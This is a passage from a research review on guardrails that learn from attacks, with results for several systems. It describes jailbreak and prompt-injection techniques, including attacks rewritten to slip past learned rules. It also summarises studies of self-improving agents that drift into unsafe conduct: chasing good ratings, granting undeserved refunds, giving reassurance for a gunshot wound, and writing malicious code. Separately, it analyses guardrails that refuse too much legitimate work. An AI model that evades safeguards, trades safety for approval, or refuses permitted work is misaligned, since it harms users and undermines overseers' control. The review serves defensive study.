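Choi and colleagues came closest to a fair test. For each of six kinds of attack, they prepared Membrane's memory with examples of the other five, then sent it a stream of requests that used only the remaining one. They ran this test on HarmBench and on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents, for 12 streams in total. Each HarmBench stream had 320 harmful requests and 320 legitimate counterparts, and each AgentHarm stream had 176 of each. Membrane made each decision before learning from it, no request appeared twice, and a frozen copy with the same starting memory served as the control. They also repeated each stream in 8 or 15 random orders so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky sequence.

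By the end of the streams, the learning copy had a clearly better combined score on 11 of the 12. On the remaining one, PAIR attacks on HarmBench, the difference was too small to call either copy better. The largest gain was against persuasion attacks on AgentHarm. These attacks present a harmful task along with arguments for carrying it out, and they succeeded 73.9% of the time against the frozen copy and 34.5% of the time against the learning copy.

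False refusals also rose on 11 of the 12 streams. On HarmBench the increases were small, and the learning copy never refused more than 5.4% of legitimate requests. On AgentHarm they were larger, and in the persuasion stream the rate rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. For every 100 harmful and 100 legitimate tasks in that stream, the learning copy stopped 39 more attacks and refused 12 more legitimate tasks. That looks like a good trade when the two kinds of task are equally common, as they were in the test, but most traffic on a real service is legitimate. If 1% of 10,000 tasks were attacks, the learning copy would stop 39 more attacks and refuse nearly 1,200 more legitimate tasks at the same rates. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the legitimate tasks in the test were chosen to resemble attacks and ordinary ones should cause fewer mistakes. Still, few services would give the two error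 rates equal weight, as the combined score does.

The streams were also easier to learn from than real traffic. Half of the requests were attacks, all of the same kind, and each attack had a prepared legitimate counterpart. The judge's mistakes mattered little under these conditions. When Choi and colleagues replaced its verdicts on HarmBench with the correct answers, final scores changed by at most 1.6 points.

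In a separate experiment, Choi and colleagues gave Membrane more preparation, with examples of the attack it was about to face, and then froze it. On HarmBench, this frozen version scored slightly higher than the live learner on five of the six attacks. On AgentHarm, where the frozen version had only 32 prepared pairs to learn from, the live learner scored higher on five of the six. Membrane needed examples of the attack, but it made little difference whether they came from live traffic or from a developer's earlier collection. Live learning is therefore most valuable when nobody has examples of the attack yet.

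Choi and colleagues varied the amount of preparation and found that most of the benefit came from the first few cells. On HarmBench, the combined score rose by about 20 points with seven pairs of examples and by 32.6 points with 80. On AgentHarm, it rose by 7.3 points with eight pairs and by 10.7 with 32. Later examples of a familiar strategy mostly refined existing cells.

Le and colleagues found a similar pattern when they froze SED partway through a run of X-Teaming attacks on an agent built on GLM-5.2. Without a defence, 23.4% of the attacks succeeded over the run. The rate was 13.4% when SED stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests and 9.4% when it kept learning to the end. The early lessons lowered attack success by 10 percentage points, and later lessons lowered it by another 4. The comparison covers only one stream, so the exact split is uncertain.

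In another run of 100 harmful requests, an attack called AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98 times against an undefended agent and 10 times against SED. Several of those 10 came at the very beginning, when SED had no policies, and the later ones were few and isolated. These results suggest that a system can learn from attacks on it, but they don't show that it improves steadily over months of use. The longest streams contain only a few hundred harmful requests, and the gains were already getting smaller.

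SED's most impressive figure comes from a weaker comparison, with an undefended agent. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection against agents, 49.0% of injections achieved the attacker's goal against the undefended agent and 0.42% did so against SED. SED completed as many tasks as the undefended agent when there were no attacks and nearly twice as many when there were, so it didn't get this result by refusing everything.

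However, the 0.42% covers a whole run that began with an empty memory. SED learns only from episodes that its judge finds harmful, and only about 4 in 1,000 injections succeeded. A few lessons may have been enough to protect the agent. The judge may also have drawn lessons from injections that the official scoring counted as failures, or some of the protection may have come from fixed parts of SED, such as the standard text that introduces the policies. Le and colleagues compare SED with an undefended agent and with other defences, so the fall from 49.0% to 0.42% measures the effect of the whole system, including anything it could do before it learned. Testing a copy of SED that never stored a policy would help to separate these explanations.

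### Six rounds of updates at Sangfor

The only evidence here from a product in daily use comes from Sangfor. Ming and colleagues followed Sangfor's guardrail from version 0, released on 30 March 2026, through six rounds of learning, each aimed at a threat it had missed in customer traffic. They tested every version on all six threats, including those it had not yet learned about. The table shows the standard F1 scores, as percentages, for three of the threats.

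| Version | Threat added in this round | Territorial misinformation | Gambling | Mathematical obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 21.56 | 52.42 | 57.95 |
| 1 | Classical Chinese | 24.62 | 58.05 | 57.40 |
| 2 | Territorial misinformation | 98.98 | 55.46 | 62.85 |
| 3 | Physical-harm misinformation | 98.85 | 59.97 | 64.69 |
| 4 | Gambling | 99.36 | 98.61 | 66.61 |
| 5 | Role-play | 98.99 | 99.03 | 68.67 |
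| 6 | Mathematical obfuscation | 99.12 | 98.20 | 97.00 |

Training on unrelated threats helped the guardrail with new ones, but not enough to deal with them. Its score on mathematical obfuscation, which disguises a harmful request in mathematical symbols, rose by 10.7 points over the five rounds aimed at other threats. One round of training on that technique then added 28.3 points. The score for gambling rose from 52.42 to 59.97 over three rounds and then jumped to 98.61.

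This is weak evidence that use by itself improves a guardrail. Sangfor learned from customer traffic where the guardrail was failing, but the large gains came after staff confirmed a threat and SESG generated thousands of training examples about it. Without a confirmed threat, the guardrail's weights would have stayed the same. A company that found the same attacks through research or its own testing could presumably have trained on them with similar results.

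Further training can even make a guardrail worse at handling threats it hasn't been trained on. After the fifth round, the new version scored 93.46 on role-play jailbreaks. SESG requires 95 for release, so it ran an extra stage of reinforcement learning on all the threats learned so far. The role-play score rose to 98.44, and the scores on the four earlier threats also rose. But the score on mathematical obfuscation, which SESG had not yet trained on, fell from 73.19 to 68.67. This happened in one round and may not be typical.

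The scores on learned threats also need caution. Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already got past the guardrail, so low starting scores were to be expected. SESG also releases a version of the guardrail only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise it trains the guardrail further, writes new data or hands the problem to a person. The published scores appear to be the ones SESG used for these decisions. If so, they are probably a little too high, because SESG kept revising the guardrail until it passed.

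Three more test sets give stronger evidence that the guardrail learned more than the wording of its training examples. Ming and colleagues built them, one for each jailbreak technique, from attacks that other researchers had published. SESG had not trained on any of them. Between versions 0 and 6, the scores rose from 74.84 to 94.03 for classical Chinese, from 82.18 to 97.08 for role-play and from 71.47 to 92.36 for mathematical obfuscation. What SESG learned helped against other versions of the same technique, though it helped much less against different techniques. Scores on six general safety tests changed little. Five rose by 0.1 to 3 points, and one fell slightly.

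The clearest benefit was speed. A round took 16 hours, or 24 with the extra training stage, and needed about 2 hours of staff time. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours for each threat. From April to June 2026, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed on it twice because the models that write its training examples are weak in such languages, and the attack went to the security team.

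### What a system fails to notice

An automatic system learns only from events that its judge or trigger picks out. Ming and colleagues tested the AdaptiveGuard guardrail on territorial misinformation, one of the new harms that never set off its trigger, and it scored only 18.80. More traffic of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because it wouldn't have set off the trigger either.

AdaptiveGuard did much better on the four threats that set off its trigger, with scores between 86 and 94. But the trigger flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples, and Ming and colleagues helped AdaptiveGuard by giving it the full set of training examples that SESG had written. With the same examples, AdaptiveGuard came fairly close to SESG on most of these threats, which suggests that finding the threat and writing good examples matter more than the method of retraining.

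The same limit applies to SISF and SED, which learn nothing from an attack that their judge misses. Their own records would also look good, because they would count every missed attack as a harmless request. Finding the missed attacks requires a test with independent labels.

### What the system could already do

A good judge also makes learning harder to measure, because it can make the whole system look successful from the start. Slater reports that 0.27% of attacks on SISF succeeded, averaged over five runs of 520 attack prompts. But SISF's fixed judge would have stopped nearly all of these attacks without any learned rules.

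Slater's held-out test separates the two contributions. SISF first learned 159 rules from 260 attack prompts. Slater then froze the rules and tested them on another 260 prompts from the same collection:

| What happened to the 260 new attacks | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A learned rule blocked the request | 178 | 68.5% |
| The fixed judge caught the answer | 81 | 31.2% |
| The attack succeeded | 1 | 0.4% |

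The overall attack success rate was also 1 in 260 during the learning phase, so the rules didn't make the system measurably safer. They did take over more than two-thirds of the work from a slower and more expensive judge, but they also blocked 6 of 260 legitimate requests. Relying less on the judge is a benefit, and it would matter more if the judge became unavailable.

The 68.5% probably overstates how well the rules would handle new attacks. Both halves of the test came from AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so a rule based on a phrase in one half could easily match a request in the other. Only 45 of the 159 rules blocked anything in the second half. In another experiment, Slater gave a fresh copy of SISF the 41 AdvBench prompts that Llama Guard 4 had missed. The rules it learned during the test blocked 5, and the judge caught the other 36. This copy had few examples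 to learn from, but the result shows how much SISF depends on its judge at first.

Le and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that SED's results came entirely from a capable underlying model. They compared SED with GuardAgent, which checks each of the agent's actions against fixed safety instructions, and ran GuardAgent on the same model. X-Teaming attacks succeeded 47.4% of the time against GuardAgent and 7.8% against SED, so the model alone is unlikely to explain SED's results. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because GuardAgent checks one action at a time while SED's judge reads the whole episode.

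### Which lessons carry over to new attacks

The form of a lesson affects how widely it applies. Le and colleagues added SED's components one at a time and measured X-Teaming's success rate, which was 50% with no memory. Letting the agent look up past attacks lowered the rate to 19.7%, turning those attacks into written policies lowered it to 14.0%, and organising the policies under more general ones lowered it to 7.8%. The stored attacks accounted for most of the reduction, but general descriptions helped with attacks that used different wording.

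Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, tested two forms of lesson in a system called HARD. After failures, HARD changes the software around an agent but not the agent's model. One model reads the record of each failure and decides what needs to change. Other models then revise either a written security policy, which the agent reads before it acts, or a set of action rules, which block particular actions. Ruan and colleagues tested each form alone and both together, on tasks kept separate from those used for learning.

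One test measured whether what HARD had learned from simpler attacks would transfer to long attacks that split a harmful goal into a series of reasonable-looking requests. These attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time against the undefended agent, 26.5% with learned action rules and 4.8% with the learned policy. An action rule covers a particular kind of action, but these attacks spread the harm over many actions that seem harmless. A written policy can describe what the agent should watch for across the whole conversation.

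Using both forms together gave 12.1%, worse than the policy alone. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the action rules dealt with the obvious failures during learning, leaving fewer from which the policy could learn more general lessons. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. The combination usually worked best on simpler attacks, although the paper contains two conflicting sets of results for these. For example, the success rate for attacks through the agent's memory is 6.7% in the text and 13.9% in the table. Both are far below the undefended agent's 63.9%, so the conflict affects only the size of the improvement.

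The learned policy was much less effective against an attacker who kept the same goal but revised the prompt after each attempt. That attack succeeded 36.1% of the time without a defence, 27.7% with the policy and 26.5% with both forms. HARD was only slightly better than the best of three hand-written defences, which allowed 30.1%, and its lessons didn't cover everything the attacker could try.

The quality of the lessons also depended on the model that wrote them. Ruan and colleagues tested HARD on attacks through the agent's memory, using several different models to write the lessons. With GLM-5.2, the agent completed 85.9% of users' tasks while under attack, up from 57.8% before any learning. With GPT-5.5, attack success also fell sharply, to 20.3%, but the agent completed only 7.2% of the tasks. More rounds of learning from a model that writes such restrictive lessons would not necessarily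 improve the system.

Choi and colleagues measured transfer by preparing Membrane with one kind of attack and testing it on the others. The combined score averaged 80.8 on HarmBench, compared with 92.8 when the preparation matched the test. On AgentHarm, the averages were 69.5 and 79.0. They describe this as keeping 87% to 88% of the performance, but a guardrail would score well above zero even with an empty memory. On AgentHarm, a full memory raised the score by only 10.7 points over an empty one, and preparing it with the wrong attack lowered the score by 9.5 points. The comparison is rough because the two averages may not cover the same tests. It still suggests that very little of what Membrane learned on AgentHarm carried over to other attacks, while a good part of what it learned on HarmBench did.

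### Who ran the tests

The results above come from each system's own developers, except those for AdaptiveGuard, which come from Ming and colleagues, who were presenting a competing system. None of the papers reports that an outside group has repeated its results. Some developers repeated their own experiments. In Slater's five runs, for example, between 0% and 0.38% of attacks succeeded, so the overall result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

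Outsiders could repeat some of this work. Choi, Le and Chang and their colleagues have published their code. Ming and colleagues have released their nine test sets, so others can test different guardrails on them. Repeating Sangfor's six rounds would be harder, because SESG builds much of its training data from the company's own collection of requests and learns about new threats from the traffic of Sangfor's customers.

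## Why can an adapting safety system become too strict?

A self-adapting safety layer can drift towards refusing too much even when nobody tries to mislead it. For example, false refusals rose on 11 of Membrane's 12 live streams, even though every attack in them came with a legitimate counterpart to learn from. Most systems don't have such counterparts, and several features of the usual learning loop tend to make them stricter.

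### Adding rules without removing them

SISF has the problem in its simplest form. Slater's filter blocks a request if any active blocking rule matches it, even if hundreds of other rules don't. A new rule can therefore block requests that used to pass, but it can't release a request that an older rule blocks. If $B_t$ is the set of requests that the rules block after *t* updates, and $R$ is the set that the next rule matches, then:

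$$B_{t+1} = B_t \cup R$$

This set never shrinks unless an operator switches a rule off. Learning can therefore raise the rules' false refusal rate on a fixed reference set or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

A safety system can also become too strict if it learns only from harm that it failed to stop. Suppose such a guardrail wrongly admits 50 harmful requests in a month and wrongly refuses 50 legitimate ones. It gets 50 examples that push it to become stricter and none that push it to relax.

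SED is less rigid because it sometimes rewrites old policies, but only after its judge finds another episode harmful. To measure the effect on legitimate work, Le and colleagues froze policies learned from attacks and gave them to an agent that had only legitimate tasks. Fourteen policies, drawn from 11 harmful episodes in AgentHarm, raised the agent's refusals from 0% to 5.1% and lowered its task score from 66.9% to 64.7%. In a chat test with 250 legitimate prompts, 40 policies lowered the agent's answer rate from 97.6% to 96.0%. These effects are small, but they came from at most 40 policies, and a system that has been in use for a year could have far more.

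*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also discard rules. CAITLYN inspects what an agent reads and writes new detection rules when a prompt injection gets past it. It lowers the scores of rules that cause false alarms and eventually retires unused ones, and a separate filter rejects rules that look too broad before they take effect. When tested on nine families of attack, one after another, the system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless material throughout, while the share of unseen attacks it detected rose from 16% to 30%.

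Drift towards strictness is therefore avoidable, but CAITLYN avoided it partly by learning little. Only three of the nine families led to a lasting rule, and 70% of the unseen attacks still went undetected at the end. In a separate experiment, the filter that helps keep false alarms down removed 20 of the 24 rules CAITLYN wrote.

### One-sided feedback

A system could repair its over-strict rules if it knew which refusals were wrong, but SISF's judge never sees a blocked request.

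Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, and have studied it since at least 2000. Someone who sorts apples finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it, and learns nothing from the ones they throw away. In the formal version, which *Apple Tasting* (2023) sets out, a learner receives cases one at a time and predicts 1 or 0 for each. It sees the true label *y* only after predicting 1. For a guardrail, 1 would mean "legitimate, so allow" and 0 would mean "harmful, so block". In the notation of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a star takes the place of the missing label in the learner's history:

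$$\text{recorded label} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the learner predicts } 1 \\ \star & \text{if the learner predicts } 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct block and a wrongful block both leave a star, so the guardrail's history contains nothing that could tell them apart.

Learning is still possible with one-sided feedback. Theorists call a problem learnable if the expected share of mistakes shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any problem learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees the correct label after every prediction, is also learnable with apple-tasting feedback, even without randomness. But a learner that always predicts 0 never sees a label. To discover that it is too strict, it must predict 1 on some cases it might otherwise reject. For a guardrail, that means answering requests that look harmful, and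 few operators would want to answer one about weapons.

Statisticians call a similar difficulty the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it makes the loan. The bank could train its next model only on past borrowers, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls the naive solution. Its predictions about the kinds of people the bank used to reject would then be guesses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such guesses may be wrong, and that nobody can measure their accuracy on cases without labels.

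A guardrail can pass its mistakes on to later classifiers in the same way. Suppose a learned rule at the toll-road company blocks every request that contains "drive", "toll" and "without". Customers' questions about driving without a tag then disappear from the answered requests. If the company later trains a new classifier on answered requests and known attacks, the only examples with this wording will be attacks. The classifier may then learn that the wording itself is a sign of harm, and deleting the original rule wouldn't undo this.

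The company can still read a request it blocked, and a person can often tell that the request was legitimate, whereas a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In most cases, a blocked request lacks a label only because nobody has reviewed it.

### False alarms that become rules

A judge that mistakes a legitimate request for an attack does more damage in a self-adapting system than in a fixed one. In a fixed system, the mistake deprives one user of one answer. SISF also writes a rule based on it, and the rule applies to everyone who asks something similar.

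Slater tested SISF's judge on 200 harmful and 200 legitimate exchanges. It caught all the harmful ones but also flagged 8 of the legitimate ones (4%). All eight involved sensitive topics such as violence or hate speech, where Slater considers caution preferable to missed harm. But at that rate, if 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, the judge would raise about 396 false alarms and at most 100 true ones, so most of the system's lessons would come from innocent users. The real number of false lessons would be lower, because early rules would block some later requests before the judge saw them, and because a toll-road assistant gets few questions about violence. Even at a tenth of the error rate, about 40 of roughly 140 lessons would be false.

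In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found this problem in SED and call it self-poisoning. In tests without an attacker, SED's judge sometimes labelled legitimate but sensitive work as harmful. Examples included adding a colleague from the same organisation, summarising a restricted channel for someone who had permission to read it, and making an ordinary change to a data field. SED could then learn from these wrong labels to restrict similar work.

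Noor and Jiang observed these errors but did not measure how often they happen. In their main control test, an agent with SED completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation tasks, so self-poisoning doesn't affect everything an agent does.

Their work also raises a question about SED's published results. The code that Le and colleagues released for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes SED learns from. If the published test did the same, the judge's false alarms couldn't have produced any policies, so the test provides little evidence about self-poisoning. A real service has no answer key, so Noor and Jiang used the judge's verdicts instead.

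Le and colleagues did see the effect in another experiment. An agent doing legitimate AgentHarm tasks scored 63.1% when SED kept learning and 64.7% when its policies were frozen. The 1.6-point difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the recorded episodes show how one mistake led to others. Some tasks reached a legitimate goal through a suspicious-looking step, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labeled these episodes harmful, and the resulting policies blocked similar legitimate tasks.

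### How small errors add up

A rule can be almost harmless by itself and still contribute to a serious problem. If each of *n* rules wrongly blocks a share *q* of legitimate requests, and the rules make their mistakes independently, the share that at least one rule blocks is:

$$\text{FRR} = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

SISF wrote an average of 240 rules per run in Slater's five full runs. With that many rules, an error rate of 0.01% per rule gives a total error rate of about 2.4%, and 0.1% per rule gives about 21%.

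Overlap between rules changes these figures. If 240 rules each block 0.1% of legitimate requests, together they would block 24% if no two rules blocked the same request, but only 0.1% if they all blocked the same ones. Rules that come from similar attacks probably overlap a good deal, so the formula will often overestimate the total. But overlap also makes mistakes harder to fix, because deleting one rule doesn't help a customer whose question three other rules also block.

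SISF's rules blocked an average of 4.38% of legitimate requests in those runs. If the rules made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each would block about 0.019% of legitimate requests, or one in 5,400. Slater's test set had 260 legitimate requests, so each rule would have a 95% chance of blocking none of them. A developer who tested each new rule separately could approve all 240 rules without noticing how many legitimate requests they block together.

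Slater's other experiments give a rough picture of how false refusals grow with the number of rules:

| Model that SISF protected | Learned rules | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 46 | 0.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62 | 1.92% |
| Mistral-7B, after half the attacks | 159 | 2.31% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 223 | 2.31% |
| Mistral-7B, average of five runs | 240 | 4.38% |

The trend is upwards but uneven, and a single request changes one run's result by 0.38 points. The effect also depended on the type of rule. When Slater allowed only text patterns, 142 of them blocked 5% of the legitimate requests, while 161 similarity rules on their own blocked none. But the patterns also stopped 279 attacks at the first check, compared with 36 for the similarity rules, so an operator couldn't just remove them all.

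Even a single new rule can make a system noticeably stricter. Liang and colleagues let an attacking model read four of CAITLYN's learned rules and rewrite attacks that the rules had blocked. The rewritten versions of 38 attacks got through. CAITLYN then learned from these and added one rule, which caught all 38 but raised the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. Liang and colleagues call this a slight rise, and it may be acceptable for one repair. But an attacker can rewrite the attacks again, and ten independent repairs that each block 1.6% of harmless material would together block about 15%. The 1.6% figure is uncertain, because the test may have been small. The rates reported for this kind of test are all multiples of 0.4%, which would fit a set of 250 harmless items, so the increase may have been from one false alarm to five. The true increase could easily be half or twice as large.

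CAITLYN's first check on a new rule wouldn't prevent this, because it tries the rule on five harmless samples and allows one false match. A rule that wrongly flags 1.6% of harmless material would pass more than 99% of the time.

### Why a legitimate counterexample helps

Many different rules can block the same attack. After the toll incident, a system could block requests for ways to avoid paying, all requests about driving through a toll point without something, or all requests about toll points, and each of these rules would have stopped the attack. The last two are too broad because they would also block the legitimate question about driving without a tag. The system needs legitimate examples like this one because it can't determine from the attack alone how narrow the rule should be.

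Choi and colleagues tested the effect of paired learning by switching it off in Membrane. Without it, the system refused about four times as many legitimate requests, with the false refusal rate rising from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. The extra strictness did not make the system safer, since the attack success rate also rose, from 9.1% to 12.3% on HarmBench and from 25.9% to 28.3% on AgentHarm.

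Noor and Jiang tried the same idea in SED after deliberately making it learn an over-broad policy. They gave the policy-writing model one legitimate example along with the attack. The agent then completed 82% of the legitimate tasks that the policy affected, up from 52%, and a second agent model's rate rose from 44% to 72%. The original attack still failed every time.

A counterexample mainly protects requests that resemble it. Even with the counterexample, the first agent could add several people to a channel at once in only 3 of 10 runs. Sometimes the policy correctly exempted requests from the user, but the agent refused them anyway because they closely resembled the attack. A better-worded policy can't fully solve this, because the agent still has to apply it correctly.

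### Is extra strictness the safe error?

Some developers would accept these costs, because a refusal inconveniences one person and a missed attack might harm many. A refused user can also rephrase the question or ask elsewhere, while some harms are irreversible. The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of allowing a harmful request, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

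$$pH > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If helping with a weapon would be 1,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate question, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even if that means refusing hundreds of legitimate users for each attacker it stops. This is a good argument for strictness about severe harms.

The same formula gives a different answer for toll evasion, where an unpaid toll costs the company perhaps a few times as much as a frustrated customer does. If it costs three times as much, blocking is worthwhile only when the request is more than 25% likely to be harmful. A policy of always preferring strictness treats both cases alike, and so does SISF, where blocking rules about tolls and weapons work in the same way.

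A learned rule that was justified when the system wrote it can also become unjustified later. The share of matching requests that are harmful, *p*, may be high in the week of an attack and then fall as attackers move on to new wording and ordinary customers keep asking their questions. One-sided feedback hides this change.

Membrane without paired learning was stricter but did not let less harm through, contrary to another assumption of the argument. Le and colleagues report a starker case from tests of SafeHarbor, another guardrail that looks up stored safety rules and a competitor to their own system. On an agent that manages customer records, SafeHarbor cut the share of legitimate tasks completed by more than half, from 87% to 39%, but gave little protection: malicious users still succeeded in 80% of their attempts, down from 97%. It did better with another model, where legitimate tasks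 completed fell from 72% to 58% and successful attacks from 32% to 13%.

Refusals can also cause harm directly. SISF's pattern about children and firearms could block a parent's question about gun safety. Choi and colleagues call over-refusal "the mirrored harm" because it denies service to the people the guardrail is supposed to protect. Over-refusal may also feed back into the learning loop. Users who are wrongly refused often try again with different wording or a longer explanation, which can resemble a jailbreak to a judge that checks for disguised requests.

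Strictness is a reasonable default for a short list of severe harms, which developers can name in advance. For everything else, developers need to know how many legitimate requests the system refuses.

### Checking a random sample of refusals

The most direct way to find out is for people to read some of the blocked requests. This supplies the missing labels without giving anyone a harmful answer. Suppose a system blocked 10,000 requests last month. Reviewers read 200 of them, chosen at random, and find that 30 were legitimate. With *N* for all blocked requests, *n* for the sample and *k* for the legitimate requests in it, the estimated number of wrongful blocks and its 95% margin of error are:

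$$N\frac{k}{n} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{30}{200} = 1{,}500, \qquad 1.96\,N\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 495$$

The system probably blocked between 1,000 and 2,000 legitimate requests. At two minutes per request, the review would take less than seven hours.

By this estimate, about 15% of blocks were wrong. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that were blocked, and it would be about 0.15% if the service handled a million legitimate requests that month. An operator needs both figures, because a low false refusal rate can make a bad set of rules look harmless.

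The sample of blocked requests has to be random. Complaints are useful for finding individual mistakes, but they come only from users persistent enough to complain. Letting reviewers choose which cases to examine causes a similar problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses decision-makers, such as judges, who select cases using information that the algorithm's records don't contain, so the unselected cases may differ from the selected ones. Mixing in some requests that the system allowed and hiding its verdicts also helps keep reviewers from simply agreeing with it.

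The 30 wrongful blocks can also help repair the system. Sorting them by the rule that fired may show that a few broad patterns caused most of them. Each blocked request is also a better counterexample than most that a model could invent, because it is a real, legitimate request that the system mistook for an attack.

SISF could collect some of this evidence automatically. It could send a random 1% of blocked requests to the main model and have the judge check the answers before any user saw them. If the judge repeatedly found nothing wrong with the requests that a rule had blocked, the system could flag that rule for a person to examine. The judge's false alarms would still go unnoticed, so this would reduce the need for human review but not eliminate it.

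Tracking changes from month to month takes a larger sample. If the share of wrongful blocks rose from 15% to 20%, monthly samples of 200 would usually be too small to distinguish the rise from chance, but samples of 1,000 would usually be enough.

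## How can learning from experience weaken safety?

Guardrails that learn from attacks tend to become stricter, but an agent that learns from its ordinary work can become less strict. Suppose customers give the toll-road assistant a high rating whenever it cancels a late fee. If the assistant learns from its ratings, it may start cancelling fees for customers who owe them. This can happen even if nobody attacks it and every rating is honest, because the ratings measure whether customers are pleased, not whether the assistant followed the company's rules.

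Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe this kind of learning in general terms. They divide a self-improving agent into four parts that can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the series of steps it follows. As in a self-adapting guardrail, an update procedure changes these parts after each task. The designer looks for the procedure *f* that earns the highest total score *u*, which depends on the record $\tau$ of each task and the feedback *r* on it:

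$$\max_f \sum_i u(\tau_i, r_i)$$

The score usually measures performance, such as how many programming problems the agent solves. Refusing to write malware doesn't raise this score, so the procedure does nothing to preserve such refusals. If a refusal counts as an unfinished task, the updates will tend to remove this behavior.

### Four routes to weaker safety

Shao and colleagues call the harmful side effects of this process "misevolution". For each of the four parts, they tested several self-improving systems, most of them built by other researchers.

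To study changes to the model itself, the researchers mainly used Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model generates coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. They compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training on three collections of harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 2.7 and 11.6 percentage points. A few of the smaller falls could be due to chance, but all four models got worse on a collection of more than 21,000 requests. Two models built for coding were also tested on 160 requests for malicious code. Their refusal rates fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. Over the same training, the four models' scores on a standard mathematics test rose by about 10 to 24 points.

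Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions used to train one model and found only ordinary coding tasks, with nothing harmful. They then trained a fresh copy on only the correct solutions, using imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Its share of safe responses fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the pressure to optimise for the task is the main cause. The experiment doesn't establish this, but it shows that a write gate checking each training example for harmful content would have passed them all and prevented none of the loss in safety.

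Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent, writes down strategies from past work and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on a public set of real software faults, then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 54.4% of them, down from 99.4%, and produced working malicious code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. The baseline agent had no strategies in its instructions, so some of the drop in refusals may come from the extra text itself rather than the lessons in it.

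In another memory test, agents learned to prefer actions that had earned good ratings over actions that were right. The researchers wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then gave each agent a new request. In one history, patients had been less satisfied when the agent sent them to hospital. When the next user reported a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4 noted the poor ratings for hospital referrals but told the user to call an ambulance. In one run, GPT-5 acted unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested acted unsafely in any case. These figures show how easily a bad record can mislead an agent, but the researchers wrote the histories to reward the wrong action, so the test doesn't measure how often real ratings would produce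 such a record.

This kind of drift can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B stayed about equally safe until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. A test every few weeks might catch a gradual decline like Absolute-Zero's early, but it could miss a sudden one like the refund agent's until many customers had received refunds they weren't owed.

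The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of tasks each. In the first task of a pair, the agent could build a tool, such as one that unpacks compressed files. In the second, using the tool carelessly would be dangerous. For example, unpacking a new file might overwrite parts of the system. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. But the researchers didn't test agents that started the second task without a stored tool, so the result doesn't show that building tools made the agents less safe. In another test, agents packaged software projects from the internet for later use. The researchers had hidden malicious code in the projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of them. This is a serious weakness, but the agents may have had it from the start, so this result doesn't show that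 building tools made them less safe either.

For workflows, they used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps that solves the most coding problems. It began with a single step in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds it had settled on writing three answers independently and choosing among them, and the refusal rate for malicious code had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step favoured detailed answers, which were often the harmful ones. Simple arithmetic suggests how much this could matter. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the final step preferred any answer to a refusal, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time:

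$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

Repeated attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so the close match with 5.6% is partly luck. A workflow can become less safe even if none of its instructions are harmful, which makes the problem hard to find by reading the workflow.

Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. They gave the self-trained model a short round of safety training on 1,000 examples. The other remedies were instructions to treat memories as references rather than rules, to check projects for danger before packaging them, and to avoid unsafe answers when choosing among several. The table gives one result for each route. Higher figures mean safer behavior.

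| Route | What the figure measures | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7B base model) | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
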